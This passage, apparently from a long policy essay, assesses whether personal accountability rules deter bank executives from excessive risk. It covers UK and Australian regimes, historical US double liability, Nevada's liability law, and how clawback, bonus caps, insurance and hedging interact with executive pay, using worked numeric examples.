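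The cases closed without action are harder to interpret, because the figures don't distinguish careful managers from careless ones against whom the FCA lacked evidence. A consultancy quoted in MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* argued that there were too many such cases for the regime to be an effective deterrent. That doesn't follow, because an investigation ought to end without a penalty if the senior manager took reasonable steps. The FCA's chair gave the House of Lords another explanation for the closures, which was that the FCA used to investigate almost every case that came in.

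An executive weighing a risk cares how likely a penalty is, whatever the reason for that likelihood. In the running example, the chance of failure is 10%. If every failure led to an investigation, and 2 in 30 investigations ended in a penalty, as in the FCA's figures since 2022, the penalty would have to cost the executive more than £75m to outweigh the extra £0.5m of bonus, far more than any penalty under the regime.

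This calculation probably understates the threat, because the FCA would surely try harder after a huge loss at a bank than in its average case. An investigation is also a punishment in itself, since a manager may struggle to find another senior job, or to collect a frozen bonus, while it is open. According to Ashurst, the investigations of all kinds that the FCA closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average.

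A third explanation, from the PRA, is that it uses the regime mainly in everyday supervision. In its letters to banks, it increasingly asks which senior manager will deal with a particular risk. In a 2019 internal survey, about 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Hickman and Brener likewise report that the lack of enforcement seemed to matter little to the people they interviewed, except as a signal.

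Supervisors may well get problems fixed faster when they know which manager is responsible. But this helps only with problems they already know about, and a manager who expects no penalty has less reason to report new ones. The record suggests that regulators enforce the regime against dishonesty, often at small firms, and very rarely against poor risk control at large banks.

### Measuring the effect on risk

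*Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) examines Australia's 2018 law, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, using a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations. The researchers spoke to executives registered under the law and people who reported to them. They found that the law made senior executives feel more accountable, and that greater accountability encouraged slower, more careful thinking.

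Talking to subordinates is better than asking only the people in charge. In early results from the project, Sheedy reported that registered executives felt more accountable than other staff, and that this was not associated with excessive stress. But registered people also held the most senior jobs, so they would probably have felt more scrutiny even without the law. The law also covered bonuses, so the study cannot isolate the effect of naming who is responsible. Executives can also feel accountable and work diligently at a bank that still takes too much risk.

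Enforcement was also rare in Australia. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh reported in *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* that the regulator had taken no action under the law by early 2021. They added that the law relied mainly on boards to hold executives to account and that boards seemed willing to do so. Westpac, one of the country's largest banks, lost its chief executive and its chairman after a money-laundering scandal. Large investors were also pressing for executives to answer for failures, so this may have happened even without the law.

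None of this evidence isolates the SMCR's effect on the risks UK banks take. A difference-in-differences study would need a similar group of banks that the regime did not cover, but the regime applied to every UK bank from the same day in March 2016. Insurers joined in December 2018, but they are a poor comparison because they already had similar rules for their senior people by then and their business carries different risks. Comparing UK banks with banks in other countries is also difficult because the UK voted to leave the EU three months after the regime began, which affected UK banks in many other ways.

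Banks were also adjusting to other rules at the time. The seven-year deferral of senior managers' bonuses started in 2016 too, and large banks were preparing for ring-fencing. A fall in risk after 2016 could have come from any of these.

It is also unclear what researchers should count. Very large losses are so rare that ten years without one would prove little. Misconduct is more common, but it often takes years to surface. Clearer responsibilities may also help banks find more of it, so recorded misconduct could rise even if actual misconduct fell.

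### Side effects

Critics say the regime makes managers protect themselves instead of running the bank well. Some people interviewed for Hickman and Brener's *Accountability in UK Financial Services* described managers who brought in lawyers early and tried to shield themselves from blame. In the PRA's survey, some firms blamed part of their added caution on not knowing what records regulators expected. Managers have an incentive to act this way, because good records help them under investigation even if the decision was poor. But Hickman and Brener's interviews also found that clearer records had made decisions more orderly, and nobody seems to have compared the quality of decisions before and after the regime began.

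References have a similar problem. Some former employers write vague ones because they worry that an employee will sue over a bad one. Firms have told the PRA that they are nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment on their record, so employees have good reason to contest one. Still, 85% of firms said the references they received were mostly or always good enough to judge whether someone was fit for the job.

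Half the firms in the PRA's survey thought the regime had made the industry more risk-averse, and small firms were slightly more likely to think so. The FCA's interviewees said that banks had tightened their approval of new products. The rules were meant to curb excessive risk-taking, so it is odd to count this as a side effect. But managers may be cautious about the wrong risks. A manager who fears blame might turn down an unfamiliar product that could do little harm and still approve a large, familiar kind of loan that could make the bank fail. The PRA did not ask firms which risks they now avoided.

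The evidence that good candidates refuse senior posts is thin. In the PRA's survey, 83% of firms said the regime had not made any senior role hard to fill. A few had trouble finding heads of operations or chief risk officers, and a few thought fewer people wanted to be non-executive directors. Others blamed their difficulties on competition for scarce skills. Some of the firms the FCA spoke to had found it harder to recruit from outside finance. Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally saw little effect on recruitment and did not support reports that candidates were demanding "danger money". All these answers come from firms and people who work with the regime, so they exclude anyone who ruled out a banking career because of it, although a firm would usually notice if it could not fill a job.

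Critics also suspect that senior managers push responsibility down to junior staff. In the survey, 93% of firms said people at the right level were making decisions, and the few that disagreed said decisions went too far up, which suggests that, if anything, decisions move up rather than down. Some non-executive directors told the FCA they were worried about being drawn into running the business. But these answers concern who makes decisions, not who gets blamed afterwards. Firms sent the PRA 16 notices about disciplining senior managers and 104 about certified staff over the same period, but there are far more certified staff, so the gap does not show that juniors take the blame unfairly. Finding out would require asking junior staff, and the PRA put its questions to senior managers and the departments that run the regime.

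## What happened when bankers' own wealth was at stake

A modern bank executive whose gamble fails may lose bonuses and a career, and occasionally pays a fine, but usually keeps their house and savings. Many American bankers before the 1930s had less protection. The laws they worked under are useful evidence because they put personal property at risk as well as pay, and because some of them changed for reasons unrelated to bank risk. Much of the research on bonuses is weaker on the second point, because it compares pay schemes that boards chose.

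### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

Under the common law, most of a woman's movable property became her husband's when she married, so his creditors could take it if he did not pay his debts. During the nineteenth century, New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married afterwards. Two bankers in the same town could therefore lose different amounts if their banks failed, depending on when they had married.

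Suppose two bankers each have $20,000 of their own, and each wife brought another $20,000 to the marriage. Their banks fail, and creditors claim $40,000 from each man. The banker who married before the law loses the couple's entire $40,000, while the one who married after it loses his own $20,000 and his wife keeps hers.

In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran used this difference to examine whether New England banks between 1867 and 1880 were riskier when their managers had married after such a law. *Bankers' Liability and Risk Taking* (2018), a shorter account of the research, describes the bankers as similar people working in similar institutional and economic conditions.

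Banks whose managers had the newer protection borrowed more relative to their capital. They made more risky loans and more fraudulent ones, and they were slower to recognise losses. In the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878, they lost more capital and deposits. The effects were strongest among bankers whose liability had fallen most.

This is some of the best evidence that personal exposure changes how bankers behave. The laws were meant to change married women's property rights, not to regulate banks, and few bankers can have decided when to marry based on their bank's borrowing. Managers who married after a law were probably younger on average, and younger men may take more risks, but age alone would not explain why the effects grew with the amount of liability the law removed. The laws removed only part of a banker's exposure, since he could still lose his own property.

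In New England, the more protected bankers were slower to recognise losses. Firms at the Financial Stability Board's workshop worried that fear of clawback would make staff hide problems, which would suggest the opposite pattern. One possible reason for the New England result is that a loss tends to grow while a bank ignores it, and the more exposed bankers would have had to pay for more of that growth. Modern employees who fear a pay cut for a problem whose damage is already done don't have this reason to speak up.

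### Double liability

Many American bankers also risked losses as shareholders. Under double liability, the owner of a bank share with a par value (face value) of $100 could lose what they had paid for it and owe up to $100 more if the bank failed. Congress imposed this rule on national (federally chartered) banks in 1864, and many states had similar laws for the banks they chartered.

An official called a receiver wound up the failed bank and collected the money. The receiver did not have to show that a shareholder had done anything wrong, and no committee of colleagues had to decide how much to ask for. Managers often owned a large part of their bank's shares, so the charge fell on the people who made the decisions as well as on outside investors.

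In the running example, double liability would change which project shareholders prefer. Without it, they gain £60m on average from the risky project, compared with £50m from the safe one, because their loss in a failure is capped at £300m. Suppose their shares also have a par value of £300m, so that under double liability a failure costs them another £300m. Their average gain from the risky project then falls to £30m, and they prefer the safe one. The receiver would only need to collect more than £100m of the extra charge for this to happen. A board that put shareholders first would then have a reason to reject the risky project, which deferral and clawback do not give it.

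Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, tested whether the rule worked in practice. They studied about 4,200 state-chartered banks during the Great Depression, up to February 1933. They compared banks in six states that had ordinary limited liability with banks of similar size in six neighbouring states that had double liability. They chose each pair of areas from within the same Federal Reserve district because the regional Reserve banks responded to the crisis differently.

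Banks with limited liability got into trouble 29% more often. They were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over, which in those years usually meant that the bank had lost much of its capital. The economists also checked whether the limited-liability states had simply had worse economic conditions, which should have hurt their national banks too. National banks had double liability in every state, and the result held up in a difference-in-differences comparison that used them.

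Double liability brought in money only after a bank had failed, so that money could not have kept a struggling bank open. Aldunate and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to how the banks behaved. In 1928, before the crisis, limited-liability banks did not borrow more or hold less cash than the others. They may have made riskier loans, or taken bigger gambles once losses had left their owners with little at stake.

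Depositors may also have behaved differently. If shareholders must contribute after a failure, depositors have less reason to rush to withdraw their money, but also less reason to watch what the bank is doing. The research slides *Does Increased Shareholder Liability Always Reduce Bank Risk* report that deposits in double-liability banks were more stable during the Depression, with no evidence that these banks had taken less risk beforehand. Aldunate and colleagues think limited-liability banks lost more deposits because they were less healthy. The two explanations are hard to separate because a bank that people expect to fail may fail when they withdraw their money.

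Other research is mixed but leans in favor of double liability. *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013) found that banks in states with extra shareholder liability borrowed less and made fewer loans for each dollar of capital. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) concluded that the rule reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability in a widespread crisis. By contrast, Calomiris and Wilson studied about 40 New York City banks between 1929 and 1933 and found that limited liability was associated with less volatile assets.

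The comparison of neighbouring banks deserves more weight than these, because it covers far more banks than the New York study and does not rely on statewide averages. Still, more than a third of American commercial banks disappeared during the Depression, and most had double liability. Double liability seems to have made failure less likely without coming close to preventing it.

### How much shareholders paid

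Tufts and Tufts (2021), in *Shareholder Double Liability and Depositor Losses in Failed National Banks*, used the federal bank regulator's records to work out what receivers collected. Over the life of the double liability rule, receivers charged shareholders of failed national banks $181m and collected $95m, or 52%. They recovered less than 18% of what they had charged in the worst tenth of cases and more than 85% in the best tenth.

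The money made up about 16% of all payments to depositors and other unsecured creditors, who recovered 63% of what the banks owed them. Without it, they would have recovered about 53%. Most of what they got back came from selling the banks' assets.

Some shareholders tried to escape liability. An insider who saw trouble coming could nominally sell shares to an associate who had no money, while remaining the real owner. Courts dealt with many of these schemes, and if a holding company owned the shares, a receiver could charge the holding company's own shareholders. But even a flawless legal claim could recover little from someone who had lost everything in the same depression that ruined the bank.

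Double liability may also have led some bankers to close their banks before they failed, an effect these figures leave out. A manager with a large shareholding knew the bank well and had a strong reason to close it while it could still repay everyone. Of the 14,394 national banks chartered by 1937, 5,907 had closed voluntarily. Some historians treat this as evidence that the rule prevented a great many failures. That is plausible, but banks also close for other reasons, such as poor profits, and the total doesn't show how many would otherwise have failed.

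### Why Congress abandoned it

The Banking Act of 1933 let national banks issue shares without double liability, and the 1935 Act let them remove it from existing shares starting in July 1937. The repeal looks odd given the studies that found the rule effective. Aldunate and colleagues cite the legal scholars Macey and Miller, who regard it as a political decision. During the Depression, receivers demanded payment from large numbers of shareholders who were already short of money. Many had taken no part in running the bank and resented paying for its failure.

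In 1933 Congress also created federal deposit insurance as another way to protect depositors, and governments supervised banks more closely. Mitchener and Richardson argue that the New Deal reforms moved the main responsibility for controlling risk from bankers to regulators. The change made sense for small savers, because deposit insurance protected them far more reliably than a claim on a bankrupt shareholder. But it did not replace the incentive to be careful that double liability had given owners and managers.

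The resentment arose because double liability applied equally to all shareholders, whether they ran the bank or had merely inherited a few shares. A charge that applied only to senior managers would avoid much of that problem, but it would also raise less money.

### Nevada's weaker liability for executives

In 2001 Nevada went in the opposite direction, for companies of all kinds, by making it much harder to hold directors and officers personally liable for damages. A claimant had to prove that they had breached their duties through intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law, so carelessness was not enough. According to the Nevada Legislature's minutes, a state senator said that people should not be able to pursue a director's personal assets by questioning a business judgement after the event.

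The law's supporters offered this protection partly in return for higher fees on companies that incorporated in Nevada (Delaware Lawyer, 2024). The timing therefore depended more on the state's budget than on anything happening inside the companies, which makes the law useful for research.

Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, used a difference-in-differences design to measure what happened to Nevada companies after the change. The companies' value fell, especially where investors had little other protection. Their operating results worsened, and they restated their accounts more often because of errors. Chief executives' pay also became less sensitive to performance, so boards did not make up for the weaker legal threat with stronger incentives.

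The rise in errors suggests that executives took less care when carelessness could no longer cost them their own money. The fall in value is less relevant to tail risk, because it measures harm to shareholders, who in the running example prefer the dangerous project. The timing also raises some doubt, because American companies faced new accounting rules after the scandals of 2001 and 2002, and Nevada companies may have reacted to them differently from the rest.

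Nevada has since gone further, with a law that removes nearly all scrutiny of self-dealing, according to *Nevada v. Delaware* (2024, since revised). Nevada passed it in response to Delaware, which had loosened its own rules to keep companies from leaving. Texas is now competing for companies too. If one state acted alone to put executives' personal wealth at risk, companies would have a reason to incorporate elsewhere.

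### The depth of exposure

The debate over UK bonus rules has mostly been about how long banks should defer pay, such as whether it should be four years or seven. The older rules add the question of how much an executive can lose once a loss appears.

In the running example, the threat deters the executive only if a failure would cost them the £1m bonus and more than £4m besides. A bank that relied only on unpaid bonuses of £1m a year would have to hold back each one in full for more than five years to reach that amount. An executive with a £3m house and £2m of savings at risk would have enough to lose even in their first year in the job.

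The table shows how the deterrent changes as more personal wealth is at stake. It assumes that the executive also loses the £1m bonus.

| Personal wealth lost after a failure | Total loss to the executive | Chance of loss that deters |
|---|---|---|
| £4m | £5m | Above 10% |
| £9m | £10m | Above 5% |
| £49m | £50m | Above 1% |

The last row shows the limit of this approach. The rarer the loss, the more the executive must stand to lose before the threat outweighs the extra bonus, and few people have £49m. Personal liability puts all of an executive's wealth at risk, not just their pay, but they can't lose more than they have. An executive already close to ruin may also gamble, because they have little left to lose. However, the calculation assumes the executive is risk-neutral, whereas most people would go to some trouble to avoid even a 1% chance of losing their home.

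An executive's liability has to last until the loss appears, and it has to be large enough to matter. In some states, a shareholder who sold their shares remained liable for up to a year if the buyer could not pay. If the executive in the example sold in year 2, that liability would have expired before the loss arrived in year 4.

Executives with large shareholdings can also lose a fortune, as they did at Bear Stearns, but their shares pay more when a gamble succeeds. Double liability increases the owner's loss in a failure without increasing the gain in a good year, so it makes the payoff less convex.

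### Whether it would work at a modern bank

No executive could pay for the failure of a large modern bank. In the running example, the risky project can cost lenders and taxpayers £700m, and taking £4m from the executive would cover about 0.6% of that. This shortfall limits compensation for the victims but not deterrence, which depends on how the executive's loss compares with their gain. A charge of slightly more than £4m, on top of the lost bonus, could deter the executive from the project.

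The size of modern banks creates another problem. A banker in a New England town could know most of his borrowers, but the head of a global bank depends on thousands of people and may never hear of the decision that ruins the bank. Strict liability would still give executives a reason to build better controls. But much of their liability would come from events they could not influence, and they would want more pay for accepting that risk.

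Deposit insurance probably strengthens the case for personal exposure. Before 1933, depositors could punish a reckless bank by withdrawing their money, and double liability may have weakened that discipline by reassuring them. Insured depositors have little reason to watch their bank, so there is less discipline to lose. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* proposes bringing back extra liability to move the cost of rare, large losses from the insurer to shareholders. But if double liability helped in the 1930s mainly by preventing runs, it would do less today, because insurance already reassures most small depositors.

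The hardest thing to predict is who would still take the job. People with a lot to lose might refuse, leaving banks with executives who own little and so have less reason to be careful. Martin Van Buren, as governor of New York, warned that double liability would attract shareholders of "low character". Aldunate and colleagues say research on actual shareholders does not support this fear. Bodenhorn's *Extended Liability at Early American Banks* found that banks with double liability had more concentrated ownership, which suggests that some investors accepted the risk and took larger stakes.

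That evidence concerns people who bought shares and could choose how many, while a salaried executive cannot reduce the risk by taking only part of the job. The UK's senior managers regime has caused few recruitment problems, but its penalties rarely exceed a modest fine, so it gives little idea of what would happen if executives could lose their homes. Banks would probably have to pay executives more, and if they did so through larger bonuses for short-term profit, they would undo part of the deterrent.

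Executives could also put property in a spouse's name before anything went wrong, which would give them the protection that the New England laws gave newly married bankers. A company could weaken the rule in a similar way by insuring its executives or promising to cover their losses. Regulators could limit this by requiring each senior executive to place a fixed sum of their own money beyond their control for as long as a loss might appear. State banking laws once did something similar by requiring directors to own a minimum number of shares. The sum would have to be large enough to deter the executive but small enough that capable people without a fortune could still apply.

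## How firms and executives offset the added exposure

A penalty deters executives only if they expect to bear it themselves. A bank can raise their pay to make up for the added risk, redesign bonuses so that a gamble is still worth taking, or buy insurance. Executives can hedge their exposure, change employer, or work where the rules are weaker. Some of these responses only make a strict rule more expensive, while others cancel its effect on behaviour.

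### Higher pay

Executives who might lose a bonus will want more money for the same job, but extra pay does not in itself undo the deterrent. If the bank adds £200,000 to the salary of the executive in the running example, the executive gets it whichever project they choose. The deterrent weakens when the bank replaces bonus with salary, because malus and clawback do not apply to salary. If a bank changes a £0.5m salary and a £1.5m bonus to £1m of each, total pay stays at £2m but the amount at risk falls by a third.

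Sakalauskaite and Harris looked for such changes in regulatory data on material risk takers at six major UK banks from 2014 to 2019. One rule they studied was the bonus cap, which limited variable pay to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders approved. Most of the largest UK banks used the higher limit. The EU has applied the cap since 2014, and the UK removed it in 2023.

The study compared people whose bonuses exceeded 175% of fixed pay, close to the 200% limit, with similar colleagues whose bonuses were between 100% and 175%. The next year, the ratio of bonus to fixed pay grew by about 12 percentage points less for the people near the limit, mostly because their fixed pay grew about 5% more. Banks tended to raise role-based allowances, which are fixed payments attached to a job, rather than basic salaries. Total pay for the people near the limit did not grow significantly more slowly.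 Only about 4% of the sample came close to the limit, so the cost to the banks was probably small.

They also used a difference-in-differences comparison to study the longer deferral periods introduced in 2016, which applied to some senior staff but not to their colleagues at the same banks. Total pay rose more for the staff with longer deferral. Banks that had been deferring more of a bonus than the rules required also cut the extra portion by nearly half, although it had averaged only about 5% of bonuses.

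The evidence on deferral is weaker than the evidence on the cap. The SMCR began in the same year as the longer deferral periods, and senior managers may have wanted more money for being personally accountable. That cannot be the whole explanation, because staff who faced longer deferral but were not senior managers also got larger rises. The data did not record changes of job, so promotions might account for some of the difference.

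No UK rule limits a banker's total pay, but the Prudential Regulation Authority hopes banks will shift some of it from salaries back to bonuses. Large UK banks were already making this shift in the pay policies they put to shareholders in 2025, according to ISS's *October 2025 UK Bankers Remuneration Rules Update* (2025).

Larger bonuses give a bank more to cancel, but they also give executives more to gain from a gamble. If the bank in the running example paid 2% of profit instead of 1%, the executive would gain an extra £1m from the risky project and could lose a £2m bonus. Under full deferral and malus, the executive would still choose the risky project unless the chance of loss exceeded 50%. The choice depends on how fast the bonus rises with success.

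### Pay that rises more steeply with success

Thanassoulis and Tanaka (2016), in *Optimising pay regulations to correct for too-big-to-fail*, model a bank that the government might rescue. The regulator announces its pay rules, and the bank's owner then writes the executive's contract. The executive chooses between a safe project and a risky one, having privately seen both. Investors learn how risky the chosen project is, but not what the other would have earned. The bank then borrows, and the executive receives a bonus based on the bank's market value before the project succeeds or fails.

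Shareholders gain from the possible rescue, as an invented example shows. Suppose the bank borrows £950m for a project with a 10% chance of failing and leaving nothing, and lenders think the government would repay them in half of such failures. They would then lose their money only 5% of the time, so they accept a promised repayment of £1,000m instead of the £1,056m or so they would demand with no hope of rescue. Taxpayers have a 5% chance of paying £1,000m, an average cost of £50m, and shareholders gain that £50m. Shareholders therefore prefer the risky project even if it creates up to £50m less total value than the safe one.

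More generally, if the bank borrows *D*, the project fails with probability *q*, and the government rescues lenders after a failure with probability *m*, the average subsidy is *D* × *mq* / (1 − *q* + *mq*). Shareholders also gain at the expense of existing lenders who agreed to an interest rate before the bank chose the project. Stricter capital requirements reduce both gains, but some gain remains as long as the bank has any debt.

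If the bonus is a fixed share of the bank's market value, the executive wants the same projects as shareholders. Clawback is meant to change that. In Thanassoulis and Tanaka's example, a risky project with a 10% chance of failure gives the bank a market value of 100, and a safe one gives it 90. The extra 10 comes entirely from costs shifted onto other people, so the two projects are equally good for society. If the executive must repay the whole bonus after a failure, the risky project offers a 90% chance of keeping a bonus based on 100. On average, that is worth the same as a certain bonus based on 90, so the executive no longer has a reason to prefer the risky project.

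The match is imperfect at other values. If the risky project gave a value of 200 and the safe one 185, the risky one would be better for society by 5, but the executive would refuse it because 90% of 200 is 180, which is less than 185. For small projects, clawback can instead be too weak.

The larger problem is that shareholders can rewrite the contract. Suppose the safe project would give the firm a market value of 95, while the risky one would give it 100 but shift a cost of 10 onto others. Shareholders prefer the risky project, although the safe one is better for society. The table compares a bonus proportional to market value with one proportional to its cube, both set so that a market value of 100 earns £1m.

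| | Proportional bonus | Bonus rising with the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Safe project, market value 95 | £950,000 | £857,000 |
| Risky project, market value 100, before clawback | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Risky project, allowing for a 10% chance of clawback | £900,000 | £900,000 |
| Executive chooses | Safe | Risky |

In this example, any contract in which pay rises slightly faster than the square of market value would be enough. The bank has cut the reward for the safe choice without breaking the clawback rule or raising the top bonus. By making pay even more convex, shareholders can bring the executive's choices as close as they like to their own, and they can scale the whole schedule up or down to keep average pay the same.

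This would also work in the running example. With £7m of bonuses exposed to clawback, the executive preferred the safe project, because the risky one paid only £0.5m more and a 10% chance of losing £7m costs £0.7m on average. Now suppose the bank pays the executive nothing on the first £50m of profit and 2% of anything above it. The risky project still pays £1m, but the safe one pays nothing. The executive now chooses the risky project, because the extra £1m exceeds the £0.7m average cost.

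Share options have this shape because they pay nothing below a set share price and pay more the further the price rises above it. A bank can also create this shape without changing the bonus formula. Tanaka and Thanassoulis mention promoting people who achieve extraordinary earnings and dismissing executives who miss demanding targets.

Their main result is that clawback works only if the regulator also limits the shape of pay. Let *s*(*K*) be the executive's pay when the bank's market value is *K*, and let *w* be the gain that shareholders get at other people's expense, which is 10 in the example. The rule is

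*s*(*K* + *w*) / *s*(*K*) ≤ 1 / (1 − *dqp*),

where *q* is the chance of failure, *p* is the share of pay the executive expects to lose after one, and *d* is the value today of £1 at that later date. With a 10% chance of failure, certain clawback and a patient executive, the right-hand side is 1/0.9. Pay may therefore rise by at most 11% when market value rises by 10. The cubed bonus breaks this limit easily, because it rises by 37% between 90 and 100. Under the limit, a risky project worth 100 can pay at most 11% more than a safe one worth 90, and the chance of clawback cancels that advantage. If the executive expected to lose only half the bonus, the limit would be about 5%, so weak enforcement of clawback requires flatter pay.

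The same model casts doubt on paying executives partly in the bank's own debt. In the model, lenders see the risk before they set the interest rate, so riskier debt pays more interest, and executives earn the same average return on it whichever project they choose. Cutting pay when the bank's borrowing costs rise could work just as well as clawback without anyone having to repay money, but shareholders could defeat that too unless the regulator limited how pay was structured.

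Clawback is weak in this model partly because the model assumes that the executive cares only about average pay. An executive who disliked risk would want more money in return for a steeper bonus, so undoing the rule would cost shareholders something. Clawback in the model also takes a share of the bonus, so it shrinks whenever the bonus does. If the executive instead faced a fixed charge on their own savings, shareholders would have to offer a larger reward for success to outweigh it.

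A limit on how pay varies with a bank's market value would be hard to write and enforce. To set it exactly, a regulator would need to know each bank's borrowing, its chances of failure and rescue, how patient each executive is, and how likely the bank is to enforce clawback. The regulator would also have to see what each executive would earn at every market value. Restricting share options would be easier than policing promotions.

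### Evidence from the bonus cap

The bonus cap resembles a limit on the shape of pay, because the bonus must level off at some point. Thanassoulis and Tanaka think it is a weak limit, because a bank knows roughly what results to expect and can make the bonus rise very steeply within that range, up to the cap.

A cap also differs from the earlier tools because it limits what executives can gain without increasing what they lose when things go wrong. Suppose the executive in the running example has fixed pay of £0.5m and a bonus cap of 100% of fixed pay. The risky project can then pay a bonus of at most £0.5m, the same as the safe one, and adding malus would make the safe one better for the executive. But if the bank doubles fixed pay to £1m, the maximum bonus also doubles, and the risky project can again pay £0.5m more than the safe one. Evidence on caps is therefore a good guide to how banks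 respond to pay rules, but it tests deferral, clawback or personal liability only indirectly.

In *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation* (2018), Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner studied the introduction of the bonus cap at 45 large banks in 14 EU countries. They compared executives whose contracts had allowed bonuses above the new limit with executives whose contracts already complied. Their data included the maximum bonus each contract allowed, which measures incentives better than the bonus actually paid. Banks cut these maximum bonuses and raised fixed pay enough to keep expected pay about the same.

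De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Deregulating Banker Pay*, studied the UK's removal of the cap by comparing UK banks with EU banks, which still had it, from 2021 to 2025. They measured changes after the government announced its plan in September 2022 and after regulators confirmed it in October 2023. The table sets their results beside those for the cap's introduction.

| | Cap introduced, Colonnello and colleagues | Cap removed, De Angelis and colleagues |
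|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | Rose for affected executives | Fell 15.4% for top managers |
| Total pay | No significant change in expected pay | Rose 18.7% for top managers |
| Credit and tail risk | No fall, and credit risk appeared to rise | No clear rise |
| Systematic risk | Rose | Rose by about 15% to 22% of the sample average |
| Benefit to shareholders | No significant change in returns | No significant gain in share value |

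Systematic risk, the tendency of a bank's shares to move with the whole market, rose both when the bonus cap was introduced and when it was removed. This does not fit a simple account in which bonuses cause risk and caps reduce it. Colonnello and colleagues suggest that higher fixed pay acted as insurance and made cautious executives more willing to take risks. De Angelis and colleagues suggest that larger bonuses encouraged executives to take the kind of risk they could most easily hedge. Both explanations are possible, but neither study tested its own directly.

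The cap's removal probably gives a cleaner test than its introduction. Average bonuses at EU banks outside the UK were already well below 100% of fixed pay before 2014, so the cap changed little at many of them. The eurozone debt crisis was also still affecting banks at the time. In *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (2023), the published version of their research, Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner call their evidence on risk "only suggestive".

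The UK results have weaknesses too. The measures based on share prices cover only six UK banks. The first announcement came in the September 2022 mini-budget, which caused turmoil in UK markets, although the increase in systematic risk outlasted it. The finding on tail risk offers limited reassurance because it rests on the price of insuring the banks' debt against default and on the worst daily falls in their shares, and rare losses may take years to appear. The price of insuring UK banks' debt for up to five years also began to rise gradually in early 2025.

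After each announcement, UK banks also borrowed more relative to their assets than EU banks did. This matters at least as much as the share price movements, because lenders and taxpayers bear more of any large loss when a bank has less equity.

The effect on pay is clearer. Top managers' variable pay rose 32.1% relative to EU banks, far more than offsetting the fall in fixed pay, and their total pay rose by an average of $2.49m each. The ratio of variable to fixed pay increased about twice as much at banks that had relied most on bonuses in 2013. Nearly a decade of regulation had apparently limited those banks' use of bonuses without changing their preference for them. For staff below senior management, the ratio did not change significantly.

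De Angelis and colleagues attribute the higher pay mainly to stronger competition for bankers once banks could offer large bonuses again. Executives may also have used the change to raise their own pay, though that would not explain the increases for staff below them. The pay data cover only two years after the cap ended, and 2025 figures were available for only seven UK and six EU banks.

They also found that after the cap began in 2014, pay per employee fell by about 10% at UK banks and 19% at other EU banks compared with US banks. They read this as a sign that the cap had weakened competition for staff. But something else probably caused much of the fall, because most bank employees' bonuses are far too small for a cap to matter, and pay fell more at the banks that the cap constrained less.

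### Insurance and indemnification

An executive who is personally liable for a loss may never have to pay it. The company may have promised to cover its executives' legal costs or liabilities, which is called indemnification. Directors' and officers' insurance, which the company usually buys, covers many claims that the company cannot or will not pay itself. Policies normally exclude deliberate fraud but cover claims of carelessness, the usual accusation after a risk turns out badly.

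In the running example, an executive who would lose a £1m bonus and £4m of savings prefers the safe project once the chance of loss exceeds 10%. If an insurer covers the £4m, the threshold goes back to 50%. The bank pays the premium, so the cost falls on shareholders, who wanted the risky project.

Company law restricts indemnification more than it restricts insurance. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, a company cannot promise to cover what a director owes the company itself for negligence or breach of duty, but it can buy insurance against that liability. Similarly, in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a company cannot reimburse an executive for damages awarded in a lawsuit brought on the company's behalf, but insurance can cover them.

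Financial regulators are stricter about their own penalties. UK rules prohibit a financial firm from paying a regulator's fine on an employee, and prohibit insurance against such fines. TSB could not lawfully have paid Carlos Abarca's £81,620 fine. Insurance can still cover the cost of defending against an investigation, which may be larger than the fine.

US rules bar companies from reimbursing executives for recovered pay or paying for insurance against the loss, but executives can buy a policy with their own money. Staff at UK banks must promise not to insure themselves against losing their bonuses.

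Since 2009, German law has required that when a stock corporation insures its management board, each member must pay at least 10% of any damage, up to a limit of at least one and a half times their annual fixed pay. With fixed pay of £1m, the executive in the running example could lose £1.5m as well as the £1m bonus, and would prefer the safe project once the chance of loss exceeded 20%. Executives can still buy separate insurance for their own share, but they have to pay for it themselves.

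Prison sentences and bans are harder to offset than damages, because an insurer cannot serve an executive's sentence or restore a career after a ban. However, the record of the SMCR suggests that executives who take bad risks in good faith seldom face these penalties.

### Hedging

An executive whose bonus is paid in shares can offset the exposure to the bank's share price by betting against it. For example, someone owed £1m of deferred shares could buy put options, which gain value when the price falls. If the bank then failed, the options would cover most of the loss.

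UK banks must make their staff promise not to hedge their exposure. Banks see little of their employees' private finances, so they depend heavily on their employees' honesty. In the US, listed companies must disclose whether they allow staff to hedge their shares, but the rule does not ban hedging. A separate law stops senior insiders from selling their own company's shares short, which means betting on a fall in the price by selling borrowed shares.

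Executives can hedge a falling share price more easily than malus or clawback, because no traded contract pays out when a committee cancels a bonus. De Angelis and colleagues add that executives can offset the risk of a general market fall by trading in the market as a whole, but that risks specific to their own bank are much harder to offset. An executive who bets against a broad share index looks like any other cautious investor, so a bank would struggle to recognise the hedge. If the bank's worst losses come in a general crash, as in 2008, the hedge could replace a good part of what the executive lost on deferred shares.

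### Changing employer

When a banker moves to a competitor, the old bank often cancels their unpaid bonuses and the new one replaces them, which is called a buy-out. The old bank used to have no way to reduce or recover the new award, so a banker could leave before a problem was discovered and keep the money. The old bank could still claw back bonuses it had paid before the banker left, but the unpaid ones might have been larger. Shearman & Sterling's *UK Prudential Regulation Authority Publishes Final Rules for Buy-Outs of Variable Remuneration* (2016) reports the regulator's concern that buy-outs could undermine malus and clawback.

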